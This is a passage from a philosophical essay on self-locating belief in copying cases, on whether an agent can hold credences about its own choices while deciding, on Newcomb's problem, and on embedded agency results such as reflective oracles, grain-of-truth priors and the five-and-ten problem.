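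On Müller's theory, what an agent will probably experience can differ from what an outside observer will probably see happen to it. Suppose you run a simulation containing a woman called Charlie and, without warning, add a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. On your screen she will probably look astonished. But nothing in her earlier state pointed to a rabbit, so the theory implies that Charlie herself will probably go on experiencing a world without one. Müller calls the astonished figure on the screen a probabilistic changeling. The theory also implies that if you switch the simulation off, Charlie's experiences continue almost unaffected. Müller accepts these results and says they are consistent, but nobody can check them from outside.

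Müller considers the bit model preliminary because its agents can't forget. A state only gains bits, so it contains a complete record of every earlier state. The model therefore doesn't cover Sleeping Beauty or a program that restarts without its records, and Müller is working on a version that would.

### Adlam's case against any required answer

Adlam argues that reason doesn't require Freya's successors to have any particular credence about which room they are in, as long as their credences are consistent. She first considers a bet in which each successor, still in the dark, can buy a ticket at price x that pays 1 dollar if her room is blue. They all reason alike, so either all of them buy or none do. The highest price worth paying depends on what they want.

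| What the successors care about | Value of buying | Highest price | Matching credence in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all hundred | 99(1 − x) − x | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The red-room successor as much as the other 99 together | 99(1 − x) − 99x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the red-room successor | −x | 0 | 1 |

Adlam adapts an example from David Albert that gives some reason to weight people unequally, though doing so may seem perverse. Five copies of a person spend a year in comas, receive food in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and end up with very different masses. On waking, each bets on which number was hers. A bet on 1 wins for two of the five copies, and a bet on 10 wins for only one. But if the person cares about her successors in proportion to their mass, 10 is the better bet, because that copy has more than half of the total mass.

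In ordinary forecasting, deciding what you want doesn't settle the probabilities. A farmer who wants the largest harvest still has to find out how often it rains. In the copying case, once the successors have decided how much weight to give each of them, the best betting odds follow, and no experiment could improve them. Adlam concludes that the "credences" behind such bets only encode the bettors' goals. On the same grounds, she thinks you may reasonably bet against being a Boltzmann brain, since most Boltzmann brains would vanish before they could use any winnings.

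A successor may have no money at stake and simply want a true belief. Adlam replies that we must first say for whom a credence should be a good guide to the truth, and that this choice again determines the answer. Her opponents can answer that we have less freedom in choosing how to pursue true beliefs than in choosing whose winnings to care about. One may care more about a heavier person's winnings, but that person's weight does not make their beliefs truer. Adlam allows that there may be stricter limits on what one should aim at in forming beliefs, but says we would then need a principle, such as indifference, that reason alone could establish.

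She doubts there is one, because we can't apply indifference until we have divided up the possibilities. Suppose you drop a needle on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long. If all angles are equally likely, the needle crosses a crack with probability 2/π, or about 0.64. If instead all distances between its ends, measured across the boards, are equally likely, the probability is 0.5. The right choice depends on how people drop the needle, and experiments can reveal it. Nothing similar could justify counting each successor once, since no process puts Freya into one of the rooms.

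David Builes defends indifference by pointing out that a successor has no reason to favour one position over another. Adlam replies that when we treat the faces of a die as equally likely, we have reasons about how it falls, and those reasons balance. In the copying case no such reasons could exist, so any other way of dividing the possibilities would do as well. Builes also argues that a successor who favours one room knows that her twins, with the same evidence, will favour it too and that they can't all be right. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if there is a single correct credence.

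Another argument begins with the case where all hundred rooms are blue and every successor should be certain of seeing blue. Repainting one room red, the argument goes, should make each successor only slightly less certain. Adlam denies this, because the original certainty rested on the fact that no successor wakes in a red room, which is false once one room is red. This position is consistent, but it implies that with one red room in a billion, a successor who was 99 per cent sure of being in it would not be making a mistake.

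Adlam faces a further difficulty, because small details can make one answer required. Suppose the researchers shuffle a hundred numbered cards and leave one in each room, where the successors can read them by touch. A successor who finds number 37 can ask whether the room with card 37 is red. This is now an ordinary question about the world, and because the cards were shuffled, the probability is 1/100. The same is true for every other number. It is hard to see how a credence of 0.9 in red could have been reasonable just before she read her card, when she knew that any number would lead her to 1/100.

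Adlam can answer here as she does for Elga's coma experiment. She agrees that whoever wakes in that experiment should have a credence of 10 per cent in heads, because his uncertainty is then superficial. But before anyone is in a coma, a man who is 90 per cent sure that he is Al has a credence of one half in heads, conditional on being either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. Adlam denies that this conditional credence must match the credence he should have in heads when he learns that the condition holds.

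She therefore gives up conditionalization when pure uncertainty becomes superficial. She prefers the two-step rule and sides with the double halfers about Sleeping Beauty, so Conitzer's two-coin example also counts against her view.

### The answers compared

The table gives each view's answer for the red room. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both give the same answer as Elga because the number of successors is fixed. The row for Sebens and Carroll is about the quantum lamp case, which has two branches instead of a hundred rooms.

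| View | Before the copying: "Will I see red?" | In the dark: "Am I in the red room?" |
|---|---|---|
| Müller's physicalist doctor | Not a real question | No physical fact supplies a probability |
| Elga | Indifference doesn't apply yet | 1/100, by counting positions |
| Sebens and Carroll | Self-locating uncertainty starts after the branching | 1/100, from the squared amplitude |
| Müller | Has an objective answer that doesn't depend on the count, but apparently no number in the bit model | Confused as stated; only the next observation has a probability |
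| Adlam | No process selects a successor | Any consistent credence is allowed |

For the successors in the dark, 1/100 is the best-supported probability. The numbered cards would require this figure, and successors who reject it just before reading the cards give up conditionalization.

If each successor should have a credence of 1/100 that her room is red, Freya can foresee this tonight. All hundred will have the same credence, so she can defer to them without having to choose one. This suggests that she should also expect red with a probability of 1/100. The doctor will object that each successor's credence is about her own room, and that Freya has no matching claim to believe tonight because nobody tomorrow will be uniquely her. Freya can make plans without settling this, for instance by leaving instructions for both colours where every successor will find them. But the doctor cannot say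 how surprised she should be by red.

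## Predicting one's own actions while deciding

Suppose the operators let the bridge program close a lane for repairs. It will decide at four o'clock, and it gives a jam at five a probability of 0.8 if it closes the lane and 0.3 if it doesn't. To combine these into a single forecast it needs an act credence, which is a credence about which of its available actions it will take. If its credence in closing the lane is 0.2, its credence in a jam is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. (Drivers who read that figure may change the traffic again, but that is a separate problem.)

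Some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about which option she will choose while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, a deciding agent does not give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she gives them no credence at all.

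Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, prefers a slightly different weak thesis, which requires only that each option remain a serious possibility for the agent. He prefers it because a credence of 0 doesn't always rule something out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but it could still happen.

The strong thesis also affects forecasts of other events. If E is correlated with an act A, the probability axioms imply

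$$P(A) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}{P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

A program with a credence of 0.4 in a jam is committed to a credence of (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2 in closing the lane. If it can't have a credence in closing the lane, it can't have one in a jam either. It can keep only its conditional credences in a jam, which are 0.8 if it closes the lane and 0.3 if it doesn't.

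### Betting on one's own act

Bets normally reveal credences because the price a person will pay is a fixed share of the prize. Someone who would pay up to 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 15 if it rains should pay up to 4 for one that pays 6. Spohn argued in 1977 that this proportionality fails when people bet on their own choices.

In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument, Anna can go to a concert or stay at home, and staying at home is worth $4 more to her. A bookmaker offers her a $10 ticket that pays $15 if she goes. If she buys it and goes, she gains $5, which is more than the $4 she gives up by not staying at home, so she has good reason to do both. If he offers a $4 ticket that pays $6, she can gain only $2, and she refuses. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so no single credence explains her decisions. They depend on whether the gain is large enough to make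 her prefer going.

Levi's version of the argument uses a bet on the option that Anna already prefers. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if she stays at home. She can safely pay any price up to 100 dollars, because she can stay at home and collect. If her credence equals the highest price she would pay, as a fraction of the prize, she must be certain that she will stay at home. But then, by the weak thesis, going to the concert is no longer an option for her. Principles of rational choice are supposed to separate good options from bad ones, but there would be no bad options left to exclude. Levi concludes that Anna should not have act credences.

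Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's argument assumes Anna is sure she will go once she has bought the ticket, which the weak thesis forbids. The argument still works if she only thinks this likely, since the offer then raises her credence that she will go, and a bet can't measure a credence that it changes. But this reasoning would also rule out credences about what she will do next year, because a bet placed now could still motivate her then. We could avoid that result by imagining that she forgets each bet as soon as she makes it. This works for next year's choices, but not when she bets and chooses at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

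Rabinowicz therefore accepts that no betting price measures Anna's credence about her present choice, but he denies that she lacks one. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives a similar case that involves no deliberation. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake, so the bet interferes with what it is meant to measure. Levi agrees that the price an agent would pay while choosing does not reveal a degree of belief about the act. His argument then depends on the further claim that a credence is useless for deliberation unless the agent can use it to calculate expected values.

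Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could in principle measure an act credence. Anna agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 100 if she goes to the concert, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to go and selling a reason to stay home, so the agreement gives her neither. Suppose her credence in going is 0.3. At a price of 30, both sides of the bet have an expected value of zero. At 40, she would expect to lose 10 as the buyer. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she therefore refuses 40 and accepts only 30. The method requires her to have no idea which side she will be on, and judging a deal by its worse side is a contested rule for choosing under that kind of ignorance. It also assumes that she already has a credence, so it shows only how such a credence could affect her behaviour.

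Hájek has a better answer to Levi's worry about bad options. Anna may doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain that she will pick the best option, she may not yet know which one it is, and she deliberates to find out. An agent who saw the best option immediately would have nothing to deliberate about. The bridge program that needs four hours to run its own simulation is in a similar position to Anna.

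### Whether act credences are idle

Spohn also argues, more simply, that Anna should choose the option she likes most, however likely she thinks she is to choose it. A credence of 0.9 that she will go to the concert doesn't make the concert any better. If act credences make no difference to her choice, Spohn sees no reason to attribute them to her.

Rabinowicz replies that even if Anna's credences about her own actions were useless, she would have no reason to give them up. Yesterday she may have had a credence of 0.2 that she would go to the concert, based on how she usually spends her evenings. She still has that evidence when she begins to decide, and has learned nothing that undermines it. These credences may also save her effort, since she needn't think hard about an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose.

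In some problems a causal reasoner can't evaluate her options without them. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Death in Damascus*, from 1978, is a well-known example. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is good at predicting people's choices, is waiting in one of the two cities. Suppose Death predicts correctly nine times in ten, and let c be the man's credence that he will flee. Then

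$$P(\text{Death is in Aleppo}) = 0.9c + 0.1(1-c) = 0.1 + 0.8c$$

If the man is 80 per cent sure that he will flee, he should be 74 per cent sure that Death is in Aleppo. Under causal decision theory (CDT), staying then gives him a 74 per cent chance of survival and fleeing only 26 per cent, so he leans towards staying. But if his credence in fleeing drops to 0.2, the figures reverse. The two cities look equally safe only when that credence is 1/2. Brian Skyrms built a general theory of deliberation from such adjustments, in which an agent repeatedly raises her credence in whichever options look better than her present mixture of inclinations, until her credences stop changing.

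Spohn objected to Rabinowicz that a theory of how people deliberate differs from a theory of what they should choose. This is a fair answer to the point about saving effort, but it is less convincing in the Death in Damascus case. There, the man has no CDT values to compare until he has a credence about where Death is, and that credence depends on c.

Act credences also matter to an agent that doesn't know its own location. The absent-minded driver needs one to work out how likely he is to be at each junction. His credence of 3/5 that he was at the first junction depended on his continuing at junctions two thirds of the time. Rabinowicz points out that if the driver uses the same procedure at both junctions, any estimate of what he does at the other one must also apply to his present choice.

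Hájek imagines someone who knows a great deal about two people facing decisions. She knows that she is one of them, but not which one. Under the strong thesis, she must not have a credence about her own choice. Since she can't tell which choice is hers, she can be sure of complying only by having no credence about either. Likewise, a program that has a copy and doesn't know which of the two it is would have to stop forecasting the choices of both.

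### Beliefs about a decision that help to make it

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, thinks that an agent needs credences about her own acts to understand them. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his view in detail. Joyce distinguishes Anna's decision to stay at home from her staying at home. If she thinks the matter is under her control, she is sure that she will stay if she decides to, so a credence about her decision gives her a credence about the act.

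Suppose that while Anna thinks about the concert, her confidence that she will decide to stay at home rises from 0.5 to 0.7 simply because staying has begun to seem more attractive. If she became more confident of rain because she wanted rain, that would be wishful thinking. But Joyce holds that a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. As Anna becomes more confident that she will decide to stay, she becomes more likely to do so, and the rise in her confidence is itself evidence that the new level is correct. She finishes deliberating when she is certain what she will decide.

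Joyce agrees with Spohn that reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is a fallacy. He also thinks that an agent who regards herself as free does not have to fit her beliefs about her present choice to the evidence she had beforehand. He calls this principle evidential autonomy.

Self-fulfilment alone does not justify that principle. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but someone who knows the coin is biased shouldn't ignore the bias before the toss. Anna's case is partly similar. If she has stayed at home on 95 of the last 100 such evenings, a friend can sensibly give a probability of 0.95 to her staying tonight. Anna may set this record aside when she considers which evening she would enjoy more, but it is much harder to see why she should ignore it if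 someone asks her for a forecast while she is still undecided.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about what to call a belief. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do. Levi accepts that people form intentions, but by "prediction" he means something based on ordinary evidence. Frank Ramsey defined credences by the gambles an agent would accept. On his definition, Anna can't have a credence about her present choice, because a bet on what she will choose just adds a prize to one of her options. But she could carry a phone that estimates from her diary what she will do. If we count the phone as part of the agent, the agent has a credence about the choice.

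Hájek's objection to gaps in credence seems to go deeper than this. In the afternoon he might have a credence of one half that he will order red wine with dinner. According to the strong thesis, this credence disappears when he starts to choose and returns when he finishes, even if he gains no evidence at either point. Conditionalization doesn't allow such changes. The reflection principle also fails, because in the afternoon he can't defer to a credence he won't have while deliberating.

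In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common in any agent that takes time to think. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler was guilty, and then learned something important. While she walks round the garden working out what it means, it would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent sure. This is a good defence of gaps in general, but Anna, unlike Miss Marple, may have no new evidence to work through. Liu and Price therefore need a further reason why deciding should suspend a credence.

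Liu and Price defend what they see as the valid core of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, and they find it in Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind. Moran calls this transparency. In the same way, you normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house asking whether you will have toast this morning, and also whether you expect to order toast. While you are deciding, the second question only repeats the first. A person who is deliberating finds out what she will do by making up her mind instead of looking for evidence about herself.

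This explains why evidence about Anna's habits is not part of her case for staying at home, but it doesn't show that she has no credence. Hájek notes that people have many credences they aren't attending to, and Liu and Price allow that she may keep a record of an earlier one. Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to consider while deliberating. On that reading, the bridge program could publish an act credence as long as it didn't treat that credence as a reason for closing the lane.

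### This morning's choice and next month's

If the owner of the guest house asks whether you will have toast tomorrow, she is asking for a forecast. You can say that you expect to order some and still change your mind in the morning. Ramsey also made an exception for later acts. A person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by thinking of her future self as someone else. Levi, too, lets an agent predict her own later choices as she would predict other people's.

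This matters when a resolution is hard to keep. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to pay 400 dollars for a year of evening classes. Finishing the course would be worth 1,000 dollars to her, and dropping out would be worth nothing. She could finish if she made the effort, but she has finished only three of the last ten courses she started. If she takes 0.3 as her probability of finishing, enrolling is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 400 = −100 dollars, so she shouldn't enrol. Even the strong thesis permits this calculation, because it uses only a conditional credence, the probability that she finishes if she enrols.

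If she enrols anyway and on a tired evening in March reasons, "I usually give up, so I will give up tonight", she commits the fallacy that Joyce describes. She may still use her record to predict whether she will attend the remaining classes, because tonight's class is worth less if she is going to drop out in April.

Rabinowicz describes a game in which a player can't choose well without predicting her own later move. If Xenia stops immediately, she and Yves each get 9. If she continues, Yves can stop, which gives both of them nothing, or pass the move back to her. She can then stop, again for nothing, or continue, which gives each of them 10. She should continue at the start only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that both of them will continue afterwards. If she is 95 per cent sure of Yves and 94 per cent sure of herself, the probability that both will continue is about 0.89, so she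 should take the 9.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time

Xenia's later move affects what she wins. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is only evidence about something she can no longer affect. Take the same two boxes as before, with 1,000 dollars in the transparent one and a million or nothing in the opaque one, but suppose the predictor is now right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. (The twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent chooses alongside an exact copy of itself, has a similar structure.)

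On evidential decision theory (EDT), the two choices are then worth

$$V_{EDT}(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$
$$V_{EDT}(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

On CDT, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, where p is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. If a is her credence that she will take one box, then

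$$p = 0.99a + 0.01(1-a) = 0.01 + 0.98a$$

The table shows how her act credence affects each theory's values, in dollars.

| Credence in taking one box | Credence that the box is full | CDT: one box | CDT: both | EDT: one box | EDT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 | undefined | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.206 | 206,000 | 207,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
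| 0.8 | 0.794 | 794,000 | 795,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 | 990,000 | undefined |

Under EDT, the act credence makes no difference as long as it is between 0 and 1. Under CDT, changing it raises or lowers the values of both acts together but never changes which is larger. A causal reasoner who starts out nearly sure that she will take one box always calculates that taking both would gain her 1,000 dollars. As she moves towards taking both, her expected winnings fall from about 990,000 dollars to 11,000. She will regard that fall as evidence that the box is empty rather than as a loss caused by her reasoning.

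The strong thesis implies that the agent here can have no opinion about what the box contains. A credence of 0.5 that the box is full implies a credence of 0.5 in taking one box, and the thesis rules out credences about one's own acts. A spectator could have an opinion, which is awkward because the agent knows at least as much. Levi accepts such consequences and denies that these are proper decision problems. His position is implausible, because people plainly can face a choice of this kind, and what is in the box is an ordinary fact about the past.

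Levi also points out that theorists often describe the predictor's accuracy as the probability of a choice given the prediction, whereas EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. To get the second from the first, the agent must have a credence about the prediction. This also gives her an act credence, which then affects her calculation. Suppose that 99 per cent of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, and that 99 per cent of those whom he expects to take both take both. If the agent's act credence for taking one box is 0.5, taking one box is worth 990,000 dollars, as before. If it is 0.02, the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box is about 0.505, so taking one box is worth about 505,000 dollars. EDT still favours one box, because taking both is then worth about 1,100 dollars.

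Rabinowicz suggests that EDT can avoid relying on act credences if the agent has only the conditional credences it needs, those about the prediction given her choice. An agent who accepts 99 per cent accuracy in both directions doesn't have this freedom. Write a for her credence in taking one box and f for her credence that the predictor expected it. Then

$$a = 0.01 + 0.98f \quad\text{and}\quad f = 0.01 + 0.98a$$

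The only solution is a = f = 1/2, so these statistics already commit her to an act credence.

Ellery Eells used act credences to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes after all. As the agent deliberates, she learns about her own inclinations. If the predictor relied on those inclinations, her final choice gives her little further evidence about the prediction, so the evidential value of each option approaches its causal value. This works only if she can observe whatever the predictor used. Otherwise, her choice still gives her evidence about what he predicted.

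### When the agent is already sure

The table has two undefined entries because the usual definition of conditional credence requires division by the credence in the condition. For an agent who might take one box,

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) = \frac{P(\text{full and one box})}{P(\text{one box})} = \frac{0.99a}{a}$$

This is 0.99 for any positive a. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, a is 0 and the ratio becomes 0/0. EDT then gives her no value for the alternative, so she can't use it to check whether she is making a mistake. Rabinowicz's weak thesis prevents this by forbidding a credence of 0 in any option. Levi's version doesn't, because it allows an option with a credence of 0 to be a serious possibility. CDT still gives both choices a value, since it uses her unconditional credence that the box is full.

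She might assign a probability of one in a thousand to her hand slipping and picking up only the opaque box. The ratio is then defined, but it reflects slips rather than deliberate choices. If the predictor foresees decisions but not slips, he will have expected her to take both boxes, so the opaque box is full with a probability of only 0.01 even if she slips. Taking one box then appears to be worth 10,000 dollars and taking both 11,000, so under EDT she should take both. If she had counted deliberate choices instead, taking one box would have appeared to be worth 990,000 dollars.

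Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by a ratio. An agent could then have a credence of 0.99 that the box is full if she takes one box, even when she is certain that she won't. But the probability axioms alone no longer determine that number, and they would also allow 0. If she set it at 0, she would take both boxes and never discover the error, because only taking one box could reveal it. The five-and-ten problem, in which a program takes five dollars instead of ten because of what it has proved about its own choice, has a similar cause.

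The agent can avoid this if she has evidence for the conditional probability that doesn't depend on what she expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, she could use the record of earlier players, in which 99 per cent of those who deliberately took one box found a million dollars. The bridge program could use traffic data from days when other people closed the lane. It could then keep its probability of 0.8 for a jam given a closed lane, even when it is certain that it will leave the lane open.

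## Ideal predictors that contain a model of themselves

Suppose the bridge program can look up a perfect prediction of its own decision before it decides. As a test, its operators have written it to close the lane if it is predicted to leave the lane open, and to leave the lane open if it is predicted to close it. Either prediction is then wrong. A contrarian program like this can contain its own complete source code, so it can submit that code to any predictor it has access to, wait for the result and do the opposite.

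An engineer can perfectly forecast a program that does the opposite of any prediction it reads, as long as the program can't read hers. But an agent that plans with its own forecasts always has access to them. Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the predictor gives closing the lane a probability of 0.7, a program that always chooses the option with the lower probability will certainly leave the lane open.

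### Why a predictor is missing from its own hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world produces data, and gives each a positive weight. Its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. Write λ(x) for the probability that hypothesis λ gives to a record of data x, w(λ) for the weight of λ, and λ* for the true hypothesis. The predictor's own probability for x is

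$$\rho(x) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\,\lambda(x) \;\geq\; w(\lambda^*)\,\lambda^*(x)$$

The predictor has a grain of truth if its prior gives the true hypothesis λ* a weight w(λ*) greater than zero. If the predictor models itself, λ* must describe the whole world, including the predictor.

Because of the inequality, even a tiny weight is valuable. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by at most the logarithm of 1/w(λ*). With a weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits over an endless future. The predictor's probabilities for everything still to come then converge to the true ones, even if the world keeps changing, as recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025).

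Listing every computable hypothesis does not guarantee a grain of truth for a predictor that is part of the world it predicts. For any computable predictor, a contrarian program can run the predictor at each step and output whichever bit it gives the lower probability. The predictor gives each of these bits a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n of them together at most 2⁻ⁿ. If the predictor gave the contrarian program a weight of w, it would give those n bits a probability of at least w. Since 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below any positive number, w must be zero. A predictor that covers every computable world therefore can't be computable, so a world that contains it is not among the computable worlds it covers.

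Solomonoff induction, which forecasts by algorithmic probability, comes close to avoiding this problem. Its hypotheses include every process whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and its own forecasts can be approximated this way. But AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent that plans with such forecasts, must also find its highest-value option, and its resulting behaviour cannot be approximated from below. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict it.

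Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If we add the first agent's best policy to the second agent's list, the second agent's forecasts change, and its best policy may then change to one that the first agent hasn't listed.

Some small lists of policies contain the best replies to themselves. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The list contains every policy that cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, its best reply is also on the list. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's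 last move, the best reply may not be on the list. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list that contains the best replies to itself.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?"

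The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, with any odds. (If T might run forever without an output, the oracle may also treat the missing probability as belonging to 0 or to 1.)

This freedom at the threshold lets the oracle handle the contrarian program without contradiction. Suppose the program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making q equal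 to 0. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and a forecast of 1/2 is correct.

If the program uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer yes 30 per cent of the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. Other programs can find this probability by asking the oracle about a series of thresholds, each of which halves the remaining range. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of about 0.001.

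It is less obvious that one set of answers can be consistent for every program at once. Suppose a table lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each possible question. The table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the rules permit. We need a table whose entries are all permitted given the behaviour they produce. For the contrarian program alone, the chance that it outputs 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1. That chance must pass 1/2 on the way, where the rules permit any q, including the current one. Fixed-point theorems extend this argument to infinitely many questions, much as they show that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomize. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that a reflective oracle exists.

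The proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to build one. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that approximates one. It starts with tables of answers to only the first k questions, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A computer can check such a table by running the programs concerned for k steps and looking for violations. When a table passes, the procedure tries to extend it to one more question with finer rounding, and backtracks if it can't. The tables converge to a reflective oracle, but nobody can tell how close the current answers are. A computer can therefore run the approximation for any length of time, but it can't consult a finished reflective oracle.

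### What agents can learn with a reflective oracle

Using this oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy. For any prior over the class that a computer can approximate from below, the class also contains the best reply to that prior. Agents that use these policies can therefore all have a grain of truth about one another. They avoid an endless calculation of "I predict that you predict that I predict" because the oracle's answers already agree with what every agent does after consulting it.

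Accurate prediction still doesn't guarantee good decisions. An agent that must also learn how its environment works may never discover the best action if it always takes the one that looks best given its current beliefs. For example, it may avoid a harmless action because it believes a single mistake could do permanent damage, and so never learn that the action is safe. By contrast, Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. Thompson sampling means picking a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current credence, and acting for a while as if it were true. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

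*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) extends these oracles beyond programs that output only zeros and ones, with separate types for actions and observations. It also uses them to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which settles a question left open by earlier work on Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, learns to predict its own future actions and chooses the best current action, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards. The earlier work showed that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI under certain conditions, one of which is that its own policy is among those it considers possible, but did not show that this condition could be met.

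### The five-and-ten problem

An agent's beliefs about its own choice can be consistent and still lead it to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The program has access to its own source code and to the rule that it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for some time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take five I get x, and if I take ten I get y". It takes five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes ten.

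Let S be the statement "if I take five I get 5, and if I take ten I get 0". Suppose the program can prove S in the time available. It then takes five and gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Given enough time, the program therefore proves S and takes the five dollars.

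The agent's beliefs are all true, but it mistakenly treats a statement that holds only because it won't take ten as information about what would happen if it did. An agent that uses probabilities can make the same mistake if it is certain that it will take five, because its credences conditional on taking ten are then 0/0, which is undefined, as in Newcomb's problem.

One remedy is to force the program to explore, for example by making it ignore its own reasoning in 2 per cent of rounds and pick a bill at random. It then takes each bill at least 1 per cent of the time, so it can no longer prove that it never takes ten, and it can learn from its records that taking ten pays 10. However, the random picks also make it take five in 1 per cent of rounds, which costs an average of 5 cents a round.

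Exploration does little harm when the worst result is a smaller banknote. But a program with a 1 per cent chance of trying a fatal action each day has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred days. Exploration is also most dangerous where the agent most needs to know what would happen, since one trial may destroy it.

### Universes that include the agent

AIXI and Self-AIXI keep their hypotheses about the environment separate from any beliefs about themselves. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. They define a universe as a probability distribution over complete sequences of an agent's actions and observations. Write aₜ for the action at step t, eₜ for the observation that follows (including any reward), and h for the history up to that point. A universe λ then gives the next step the probability

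$$\lambda(a_t, e_t \mid h) = \lambda(a_t \mid h)\;\lambda(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

The factor λ(aₜ | h) describes how the agent behaves, and the other describes how its surroundings respond. An embedded Bayesian agent spreads its credence over many universes and averages their predictions into a single forecast ρ of its own next action and its next observation.

The agent also learns from what it does. After action a, it changes its credence in each universe to

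$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Suppose the bridge program knows that another program runs a nearby tunnel. Each may be cautious or bold, and the bridge program doesn't know which it is. It has a credence of 0.45 that both are cautious, 0.45 that both are bold, and 0.05 in each mixed case. If it does something that only a cautious program would do, its credence that the tunnel program is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the two programs haven't communicated. These credences are reasonable if both programs might run the same underlying model, or if training on similar problems tends to produce similar solutions.

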